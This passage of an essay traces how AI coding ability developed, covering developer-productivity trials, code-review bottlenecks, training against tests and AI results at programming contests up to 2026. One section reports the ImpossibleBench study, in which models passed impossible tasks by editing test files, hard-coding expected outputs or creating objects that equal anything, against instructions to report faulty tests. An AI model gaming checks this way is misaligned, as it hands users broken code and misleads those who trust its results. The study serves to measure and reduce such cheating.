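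In a later reply to Dijkstra, *On Natural Language Programming*, Syme (2025) argues that well-written English is now enough to guide computers repeatedly through useful tasks. Another reply, the blog post *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, questions whether most software ever had the precision that Dijkstra wanted. Product managers write the requirements for business applications in ordinary language, and teams often find out what "correct" means only while building and testing. If so, human programmers have always had to deal with the vagueness of English.

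### Does checking cost more than writing?

Meyer's complaint includes the testable claim that checking generated code may take longer than writing it would have, if a programmer has to examine every line as suspiciously as Meyer did.

Suppose a function takes w minutes to write by hand. With a model, the programmer spends a minutes on the request and c minutes on checking the result, and with probability f the result is useless and she writes the function herself after all. The model saves time on average only if

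a + c + f·w < w

With w = 30, a = 3, c = 10 and f = 0.4, the left side is 25, so the model saves her five minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes instead, the left side is 35, and using the model takes five minutes longer than writing the code herself. *Programming AIs worry me* (Computer Things, 2023) calls Copilot "a goddamn delight" when used for one or two lines at a time, which take only a glance to check.

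Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran METR's first randomised trial of how AI affects experienced developers' productivity. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were demanding, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, producing more lines of code with AI would not by itself count as higher productivity.

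The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers a 38% reduction.

This was the best evidence the skeptics ever had on this point, and it also showed that programmers' own impressions of their speed are unreliable. Its scope was narrow, however. The developers knew their code extremely well, which makes w small, and the projects had high standards, which makes c large. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The 19% figure also covers everything from writing prompts to repairing bad output, so it does not by itself show that checking was the main cause of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence that five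 contributed. They explicitly declined to conclude that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would not speed up the same developers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who were all paid $50 an hour. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference to the time taken.

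METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and one never completed any task that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

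An independent reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the saving at 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR (2026) says in a progress report that the new data suggest "material acceleration". That is a generous reading of intervals that include zero, but the missing tasks do point to a speedup. The general claim that checking a model's code takes more work than writing it was true of one demanding setting in early 2025 and was probably false there within a year.

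### More code and a longer queue

Both trials timed only the developer who did the task. In most companies, a programmer submits changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews them before they are added to the shared code. The work of checking the code may therefore have moved to a reviewer whose time METR did not measure.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from an analytics company that records the firms' coding, task lists and calendars. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that had not. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, which nobody can verify directly. Early assistants like Copilot had little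 effect. Agents raised the amount of code by 30%, but the number of completed tasks did not rise significantly. Ars Technica reported the study in October 2026, and Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reproduced the figures on review.

That headline was soon out of date, because Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14 using data from 655 firms up to August 2026. The software developer Chris Woodruff lists the new estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

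| Change after a firm adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The November estimate for completed tasks is above the August version's upper limit. Agents now seem to produce more finished software, though this increase is much smaller than the increase in code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, shows a similar pattern. Autocomplete and agents together raised commits by 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. The gap was wider for agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%, according to IT Brew.

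So Brooks's arithmetic describes these years quite well, but it doesn't show that writing code was always the easy part. A director of engineering for Claude Code, whom O'Reilly quotes, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more and that verification, review and security have replaced it as bottlenecks. This implies that writing code used to be a bottleneck for her team.

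Some of the review queue comes with the job, since colleagues review a new hire's code too. But in the August data, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled after firms adopted agents, which suggests that the code was also faulty, or at least a poor fit with what reviewers wanted. The reviewers seem to have coped, since Woodruff reports no significant change in bug reports per developer. He also notes that firms willing to pay for analytics may be unusually well run and that the study has no data on outages. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compares five agents, likewise found that the feared maintenance burden had not yet appeared. The agents differed a great deal, however. Relative to the same baseline, the odds that a project later undid a change were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst.

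In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, and that keeping humans as compulsory reviewers is a dead end. If he is right, the review bottleneck comes from a custom that firms could drop, though few have tried. About 80% of the firms in the August data had some AI review tool by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments. In a simulation by Chen and Stratton, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding.

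### Work that nobody has specified

The engineers' view also implies that models should do worse on tasks that involve less coding and more deciding what is worth doing. The research group Epoch AI tests this on its own work, with tasks such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. Its staff grade the results by the standard they expect of one another. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

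A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks, met the standard on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. These failures count as limits of the models under the new-hire test, because Epoch's employees meet the standard. However, the tasks come from one small organisation, and most are not programming.

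By 2026 defenders of the engineers' view had largely conceded that models could write the code. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer, summarises work by the software engineering researchers Mary Shaw and Marcus Borg, who hold that people must still decide what to build and judge whether the result fits the larger system. He goes further, saying that creating good abstractions for large systems "remains fundamentally human". This is plausible as a description of 2026, and Epoch's results are consistent with it. It has also held so far as a forecast, but nothing about the job supports it, since a model could in principle learn to design systems. Littman's last reason for doubt is stronger. A model "can't pick the goal for you", he wrote, and however capable models become, whether a program does what its users want will still depend on what they want.

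## The view that scale and training against tests would remove the limits

Matt Welsh drew the opposite conclusion from the same products. He had taught computer science at Harvard and directed engineering at Google before co-founding Fixie.ai, a start-up built on language models. In "The End of Programming", published in January 2023, Welsh called it "totally obvious" that AIs would ultimately write all programs, with people supervising at most. He wrote that early computer engineers had to understand semiconductors, but most programmers today have almost no idea how a processor works. He expected future computer scientists to be similarly unfamiliar with source code.

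Welsh's evidence was the speed of progress in image generation. OpenAI had announced two versions of DALL-E only 15 months apart, and the second was far better. In the slides of a May 2023 talk, *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023), he wrote that Copilot needed only more data and computing power to get really good, and that both were abundant. He also estimated that an engineer costs $1,200 a day and that GPT-3 could write the same amount of code for $0.12. His inputs were 100 lines a day, 10 tokens a line and $0.02 per thousand tokens, which come to $0.02. Neither GPT-3 figure covers failed attempts or the wages of the human reviewer Welsh still included in his imagined team. The talk also included a pitch for his company's platform.

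Welsh expected AI to write ordinary programs and trained models to replace most programs altogether. The agents of 2026 fit only the first forecast, since they still produce source code in ordinary languages. He gave no deadline beyond "ultimately," so his essay is as hard to score as many skeptical ones. Other optimists were more specific, and in 2022 a few bet money on fast progress by accepting a wager that the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had offered against it.

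The essay gives little detail on how code models would improve. Technical papers of the time made a stronger case, based on an unusual property of code.

### Programs can be checked by running them

A computer can automatically run a program against a set of tests and reject a faulty one in moments, whereas somebody has to read an essay or a translation to judge it, and readers disagree. Chen and colleagues drew this contrast between code and ordinary prose when they introduced Codex, and *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) noted that the precision of the check makes it a reliable reward for training. Developers can also use the check after training to choose among several programs or to repair one.

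The advantage depends on somebody being able to supply the check. In August, Willison (2026) quoted the software entrepreneur Paul Dix on a million-line program that AI had written and then refined until it was reliable. Dix was astonished by it, but added the condition that people "build a verification system and give proper direction". An existing version of the program in another language had served as the reference. Tests cannot determine what a company's refund policy should be, so the engineers' point about choosing goals is unaffected.

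### Larger models and more data

The argument from scale begins with a regularity. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Chen and colleagues found that the loss of their Codex models on unseen Python code fell with the number of parameters N roughly as

loss ∝ (N / 59,200,000)^(−0.13)

Since 10^(−0.13) is about 0.74, every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 26%. Larger models also succeeded more often at writing programs, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found a similar pattern in other families of models. These results were public by February 2022.

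The Codex results left room to doubt that size alone would be enough. A Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of HumanEval on the first try, and one 40 times as large solved 28.8%. Chen and colleagues found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of model size. In 2023 WizardCoder solved 73.2% with 34 billion parameters, but a logistic curve through the two Codex scores doesn't reach that level until about 16 trillion. Better data and tuning must account for most of the difference, although WizardCoder's lack of progress at predicting outputs suggests that some of the gain was specific to exercises like HumanEval's. The optimists were therefore right about how fast models would improve, but parameter counts don't explain that pace well.

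The other half of Welsh's claim concerned data, and on this point he had informed critics. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026, which might slow progress. A 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) moved the projected date for using up all public human text to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. By then, researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as hand-picked sources, and that a model can benefit from training on the same text several times.

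The concern about the supply of human-written text was reasonable, and "abundant" was too quick an answer to it. But a model that trains against tests generates its own attempts, so it needs enough problems with reliable checks. The 2022 deadline has passed, and code models are still improving quickly.

### Generating many programs and filtering them

A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if there is a way to identify its successes. Codex's results with a hundred samples showed this in 2021, and AlphaCode relied on it in February 2022, so this mechanism was also publicly known.

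Filtering is the hard part when few tests are available. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an elaborate filtering method built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. A version of OpenAI's o1 model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem. It also wrote generators for random test inputs, and the software ran every program on 256 of these inputs. Nobody knew the right outputs, but correct programs have to agree with one another, while wrong ones often disagree. The software therefore grouped programs whose outputs matched on every input, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. These earned 213 points, whereas 50 random choices per problem would have averaged 156. Allowing 10,000 submissions per problem raised the score to 362, so the model had often written good programs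 that the software did not choose.

Davis expected the number of attempts needed to grow exponentially as programs got longer. Sampling alone would not overcome that growth, so the model has to be trained to make each attempt more likely to succeed.

### Rewarding the programs that pass

Next-token training rewards a model for resembling existing code, even where a program that looks different would work just as well. Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes rewards it for code that works. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, had a model write programs, ran the tests, and gave each program a score:

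| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

The training then made high-scoring programs more probable. Le and colleagues published this method in July 2022. The idea was right, but their model solved only slightly more than 2% of the problems in APPS, a benchmark of interview and contest questions, on the first try. Few readers would have predicted from that result that the method would succeed.

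The clearest public account of the method at scale comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a large model that had learned only by predicting text, and trained it on mathematics, logic and programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them against the known solution or a set of test cases and, leaving aside a further reward for correct formatting, gave 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. The training software then compared each answer with the other 15:

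advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of passing answers more probable and those of failing answers less probable. A cap on the effect of each update and a penalty for drifting far from an earlier version of the model keep training stable. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 problems in each, which comes to about 5.3 million answers, far too many to pay people to grade.

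Under this formula, if all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model must already succeed sometimes, which pretraining on text makes possible. This dependence on pretraining is probably a large part of why the method helped DeepSeek's model, with 671 billion parameters, so much more than it helped Le and colleagues' model, with 770 million. It also means that scale and reinforcement learning were compatible explanations of progress.

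Researchers still dispute whether training against tests improves a model's reasoning or only makes it more likely to produce right answers it could already find by repeated sampling (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*). The distinction matters for how far the method can go, but much less for the forecasts of 2021–2023, because a programmer who gets on the first try what used to take a hundred tries has a far more capable tool.

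Training against tests works best when the tests run quickly. Guo and colleagues reported in January 2025 that they had done little of this training on software engineering tasks because the tests took too long to run. As a result, they said, R1 was not much better at such tasks than DeepSeek's previous model. The early gains were therefore larger on short, self-contained programs.

### Reasoning before answering

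Asking a model to write out its steps before answering was a known technique by 2022, and Welsh's essay cites two papers on it. Readers that year could not have known what would happen when developers rewarded models for reasoning that led to right answers. The public first saw the result in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1.

DeepSeek's experiment shows how the behaviour can arise. Guo and colleagues gave R1-Zero, the first version of their model, no examples of good reasoning and rewarded it only for its final answers and their format. During training, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches. Its first-try accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On hard programming problems, OpenAI's o3 model came to check its solution by writing a second program that was slow but simple enough to be hard to get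 wrong, running both on small inputs, and comparing the results. o3 did not use the grouping and ranking procedure that OpenAI's researchers had designed by hand for o1, but it outscored the o1 system that did.

Evidence from 2023 had pointed the other way. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer questions, review their answers and try again, without telling them whether they had been right. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The models could not tell which of their answers were correct, so they often replaced correct ones.

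This result was sound for the models of 2023, and the "Yet" in the title left open whether later models would do better. R1-Zero's training produced useful self-checking, although Guo and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement was due to it. The finding was less discouraging for code than the title suggests, because Huang and colleagues made an exception for programs with unit tests, for which they called running the code "the perfect verifier".

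### Edit, run, read the error, repair

An agent puts that check inside a loop. One of the HumanEval problems asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer worked like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

A Python set holds no duplicates and keeps no particular order. The function's third line sorts the common elements, but the last line puts them back into a set, which can undo the sorting. An agent could find and fix the fault as follows.

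1. It writes a test that calls the function with `[6, 8, 1]` as both lists, and runs it.
2. The test fails. The report gives the expected result, `[1, 6, 8]`, and the actual one, `[8, 1, 6]`.
3. The surrounding software adds this report to the text in front of the model. The right elements in the wrong order point to a sorting fault, and the model now predicts its next tokens with that clue available.
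4. It changes the last line to `return shared`.
5. It runs all the tests again, they pass, and it stops.

The loop does not require the model to write correct code on the first try or to predict what the code will do without running it. Failures at these two tasks had been central to the skeptics' evidence.

Parts of the loop of testing and repairing code were published early. Le and colleagues' 2022 system sent failed programs and their error messages to a separate repair model. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, April 2023) showed that general models could do the repair with only examples in the prompt and no extra training. Accuracy rose by up to 12% where unit tests were available and by 2–3% on database queries that had none.

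Skeptics could object that a repair takes another call to the model, which could be used for a fresh attempt instead. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches at equal numbers of programs. With ten first drafts and one repair of each, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh attempts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times its rate with 22 fresh attempts. GPT-4 was poor at working out what had gone wrong. When human programmers explained the faults instead, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

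A reader in 2022 or 2023 could therefore fairly have judged the loop a modest improvement. Later work trained models to use it well. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes methods that reward a model for the final result of several rounds of feedback, and adds a trained tester that reads each program and writes tests for its likely faults.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

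ChatGPT's faulty function had passed every HumanEval test for its problem. The tests used lists such as `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, whose common elements happen to come out of a set in order. An agent with only those tests would have stopped after its first run, leaving the bug in place. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) caught the fault by raising the average number of tests per problem from under 10 to 764. Across 26 models, the larger test suite cut success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on the number of attempts. Scores from 2021–2023 were therefore somewhat inflated, as skeptics suspected, but most of the programs that had passed the original tests also passed the larger suite.

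A model under pressure to pass can also exploit weak tests in ways that no honest programmer would. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning answers because models in training learn to fool such judges. Ordinary tests are harder to exploit, but models can still do it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the task's description, for example by changing an expected count from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty tests, so any pass meant that the model had broken its instructions.

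GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these impossible tasks based on real repositories, but only 2.9% of a similar set based on contest problems. Some models edited the test files. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer it required, or created objects that counted as equal to anything. Training on test results may well encourage such behaviour, though the experiment did not examine its cause. Because these tasks could not be passed honestly, the 76% does not show how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work.

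Simple measures reduced cheating a good deal. On another set of repository tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could submit a request for human help. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer use test results to revise their code.

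## Could models reach the level of contest programmers?

Programming contests keep their tests hidden, which rules out most of this cheating. Thousands of people also attempt the same problems under the same time limit, so contests offered the clearest comparison between code models and human programmers.

### Contest problems and Codeforces ratings

A contest on Codeforces or a similar site typically gives entrants five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem describes a task in a few paragraphs, often as a story, and includes at least one small example input with its correct output. Entrants submit programs, which a server runs on hidden tests with limits on time and memory. Entrants learn whether a program passed but not always why it failed, and they receive penalties for wrong submissions.

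The hard part of a contest problem is usually finding a method that is fast enough. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, give the example of Backspace, a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty. Someone types a string letter by letter but may press the Backspace key in place of any letter. The program must decide whether this can leave a given second string on the screen. Typing "ababa" this way can leave "ba" but not "bb". The strings can be 100,000 letters long and the program has two seconds, so it can't try every combination of keypresses.

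The solution compares s and t from the end. If the last letters match, it moves back one letter in both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, which erased the letter before it. The solution therefore skips those two letters of s and compares again.

Codeforces rates its entrants much as chess organisations rate players, with a version of the Elo system. The formula predicts that a competitor rated A will finish ahead of one rated B with probability

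P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. After each contest, entrants who placed higher than their ratings predicted gain points, and those who placed lower lose them. Problems have ratings on the same scale. Backspace is rated 1500, and a competitor rated 1238 should solve problems of that difficulty about 18% of the time. The best competitors in the world have ratings above 3500.

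### How AlphaCode worked

Li and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaCode's language models, which had up to 41 billion parameters, on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub. They then trained the models on 13,328 contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. Each of these training examples included a label marking the solution as correct or incorrect. When AlphaCode attempted a new problem, the label was always set to "correct". The system then worked in four steps.

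1. The model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the software put randomly chosen topics and difficulty ratings into the prompt.
2. The software ran every program on the examples in the problem statement and threw out those that failed, which was about 99% of them. For roughly one problem in ten, no program passed.
3. Thousands of programs could still remain. A second model wrote additional test inputs, and the software grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on them, as OpenAI's software later did with o1's programs.
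4. The software submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They simulated its participation by submitting its programs to the site's judge and estimating the time penalties it would have received. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, which put it slightly below the middle. With the worst possible time penalties, 77.2% would have done better. When they lifted the limit of ten submissions, the share fell to 48.8%, but AlphaCode then needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, up from 2.4.

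AlphaCode's estimated rating was 1238, higher than 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. This standing is better than its below-median finish in contests, probably because stronger competitors enter more contests. AlphaCode mostly solved the easier problems, though it solved one rated 1800.

It could not have memorised the answers. Everything in its training data was public by July 14, 2021, months before these contests took place.

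### Reactions in 2022

Mikhail Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, said in DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) that AlphaCode's results exceeded his expectations. He had been "sceptical" because even simple contest problems often require people to invent an algorithm as well as write it down. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, called the result "absolutely astounding". He accepted the usual objections, including that the model generated a million candidate programs and that the problem statements were artificially complete. But he wrote that, compared with AI when he was a student, it was as if a dog were now holding conversations in English and people were complaining that it wasn't very eloquent.

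J. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a commentary for the journal Science when it published the AlphaCode paper in December 2022. SciTechDaily quotes his conclusion that AlphaCode did remarkably well on unseen problems "regardless of the degree to which it 'truly' understands the task". According to GeekWire, he was most surprised that AlphaCode had no built-in knowledge of the structure of computer code. That is true of the language model, but as Davis had already pointed out, people had written the software that filtered and selected its programs, with little or no machine learning.

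Davis also quantified his worry about program length. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems with solutions of about 20 lines. If every further 20 lines multiplied the number of samples by another million, a 200-line program, the length of a standard second-year assignment, would need (10^6)^10 = 10^60 samples. He compared AlphaCode to monkeys typing Hamlet, remarkably well trained but still needed in great numbers. A colleague of Aaronson's independently made the same point, which Aaronson added to his post, writing that the exponential growth in samples was "imposing a limit on the size of the programs you can scale to".

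Davis's second objection was that AlphaCode depended on the examples in the problem statement. He thought that without them, human contestants would mostly manage with a little more work, while AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100.

DeepMind's results gave some support to the worry about cost. On one set of problems, AlphaCode solved 21.0% with a thousand samples per problem and 34.2% with a million, or about 4.4 percentage points more for every tenfold increase. At that rate, solving 80% would take more than 10^16 samples per problem. Li and colleagues wrote that "the costs quickly become prohibitive", but they also found that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so a better model could match a weaker one with exponentially fewer samples. Alexander Kruel, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, made a similar argument, noting that AlphaCode was much smaller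 than the largest language models of the day.

A skeptic reading the paper in 2022 could reasonably doubt that mass sampling would ever bring a model to expert level. But the commenter on Una_Shem's post who said no model would beat the site's star this century had to assume much more, that the model generating the samples would hardly improve.

### Old problems and new ones

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the machine learning engineer Horace He tried the model on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, with more damaging results. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would fall on the old problems was 1 in 184,756.

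In an essay on GPT-4 and professional benchmarks, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published up to early September 2021 and failed those published after the middle of that month. OpenAI had said that most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had memorised at least some of the problems and that its scores on old material were not a reliable measure of skill.

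This was a fair inference. Easy problems from 2020 and 2022 require much the same ability, so a large performance gap between them needs an explanation, and memorisation would produce a sudden drop exactly when it occurred. OpenAI's own technical report also gave GPT-4 a Codeforces rating of only 392.

The finding showed that GPT-4's answers to old problems overstated its ability. It was much weaker evidence that later models would also fail on new problems, since AlphaCode had already solved some by making a great many attempts at each.

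LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that Naman Jain and colleagues released in 2024, made the comparison a routine precaution. It collects contest problems with their publication dates, so researchers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data.

### Reasoning models and the hard problems

OpenAI first competed at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in 2024, with a version of o1 specially trained for the event. It earned 213 points and narrowly missed a bronze medal. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the IOI committee let OpenAI enter and provided a portal for submitting programs under the contestants' conditions.

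OpenAI's o3 outscored it without such preparation. In simulated Codeforces contests from after its training data ended, o3 reached a rating of 2724, compared with 808 for GPT-4o, a general model without o3's training in reasoning. By the rating formula, o3 should finish ahead of AlphaCode more than 5,000 times for each time it finishes behind.

*LiveCodeBench Pro*, released in June 2025, gave skeptics one more strong result. It used recent problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which olympiad medallists analysed. Without tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt, and no model solved any of the hard ones. o3's rating had partly concealed this weakness, because a model can earn a high rating by solving easy and medium problems quickly and reliably.

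*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), published the same month, reported better results. It compared models with the medal thresholds of past contests and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini reached medal level at both the IOI and the ICPC World Finals. But the problems were old, so after the GPT-4 episode a cautious reader had reason to trust the score of zero more.

Small models continued to solve almost none of the hard problems for some time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) reported that a 30-billion-parameter model using tools solved 2.2% of the hardest group of problems from the first quarter of 2025 and none from the second quarter.

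### The contests of 2025 and 2026

Live contests avoid contamination because nobody outside the organising committee has seen the problems. Besides the IOI, two others are relevant here. At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three university students share one computer, and a problem counts only if the program passes every test. The Japanese site AtCoder holds an annual World Tour Finals for about a dozen top competitors. Its algorithm division is a conventional contest. In its heuristic division, contestants spend many hours on one optimisation problem that is too hard to solve perfectly in practice, and the best score wins.

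| Contest | AI result | Time and attempts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI: sixth against 330 people | Two days of five hours; 50 submissions per problem | Online track for AI |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems; Google: 10 | Five hours | Run alongside the human contest |
| AtCoder heuristic 2025 | OpenAI: second | Ten hours | Exhibition match |
| AtCoder heuristic 2026 | OpenAI: first | Two days; five minutes between submissions | Exhibition match |
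| AtCoder algorithm 2026 | OpenAI: first, 5 of 5 problems | Seven hours; five-minute penalty per wrong attempt | Exhibition match |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia: 535.4 of 600 points | Two days of five hours; 50 submissions per problem | Unofficial, unsupervised |

OpenAI achieved a gold-level score at the 2025 IOI by using several general models together, none of them trained specially for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. Within months, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reported in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* that they had reached a gold-level score on the same problems using gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Their method of generating many programs and grouping them by behaviour descended from AlphaCode's.

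At the ICPC finals, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems. An unreleased OpenAI model solved the last one, which no human team solved, on its ninth submission. Willison (2025) confirmed with an OpenAI researcher that the company's models could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students.

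The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's system by about 9.5% in that year's AtCoder heuristic final, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the algorithm division. But an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI placed 21st among 1,000 people in a regular AtCoder heuristic contest in May 2025, and later won a four-hour one with 804 human entrants.

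The 2026 finals were one-sided. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers picked a heuristic-division problem meant to favour people. OpenAI's system still won, and Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

The algorithm final was harder for the system than its score suggests. It solved the first three problems quickly, but after two hours it had repeatedly failed at the other two, each worth 2,500 points. It solved one after about three hours and the other later, for the full 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved the third or fifth problem. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little software that let it use more computing power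 during the contest. It had no internet access. He said the system could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* offered a bonus of 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the system and came first.

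Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe the best-documented result, from the 2026 IOI in Tashkent, in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They ran an Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters during the contest, before the problems were public and without internet access. The model generated 200 programs per problem in each of four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth. After each round it submitted ten, then used the judge's partial scores to write better ones. It scored 535.4 points, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the 498.27 scored by the top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China.

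The organisers did not supervise this run, and it used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, so the contest was equal only in time and submissions. In five later runs with a simpler version of the method, scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest would have fallen just short of Xu's. Even so, 1,800 programs per problem is far fewer than AlphaCode's million, and these problems were much harder than the ones AlphaCode usually solved.

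An ordinary model with an ordinary prompt may do much worse than the leading systems. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested an AI solver on three IOI tasks. The solver averaged 67 points out of 100 on one task, well above the average contestant, but scored below the average contestant on the other two. The contestants worked under different conditions, so the comparison is indirect, but it shows how much the leading results depend on the best models and a lot of computing power.

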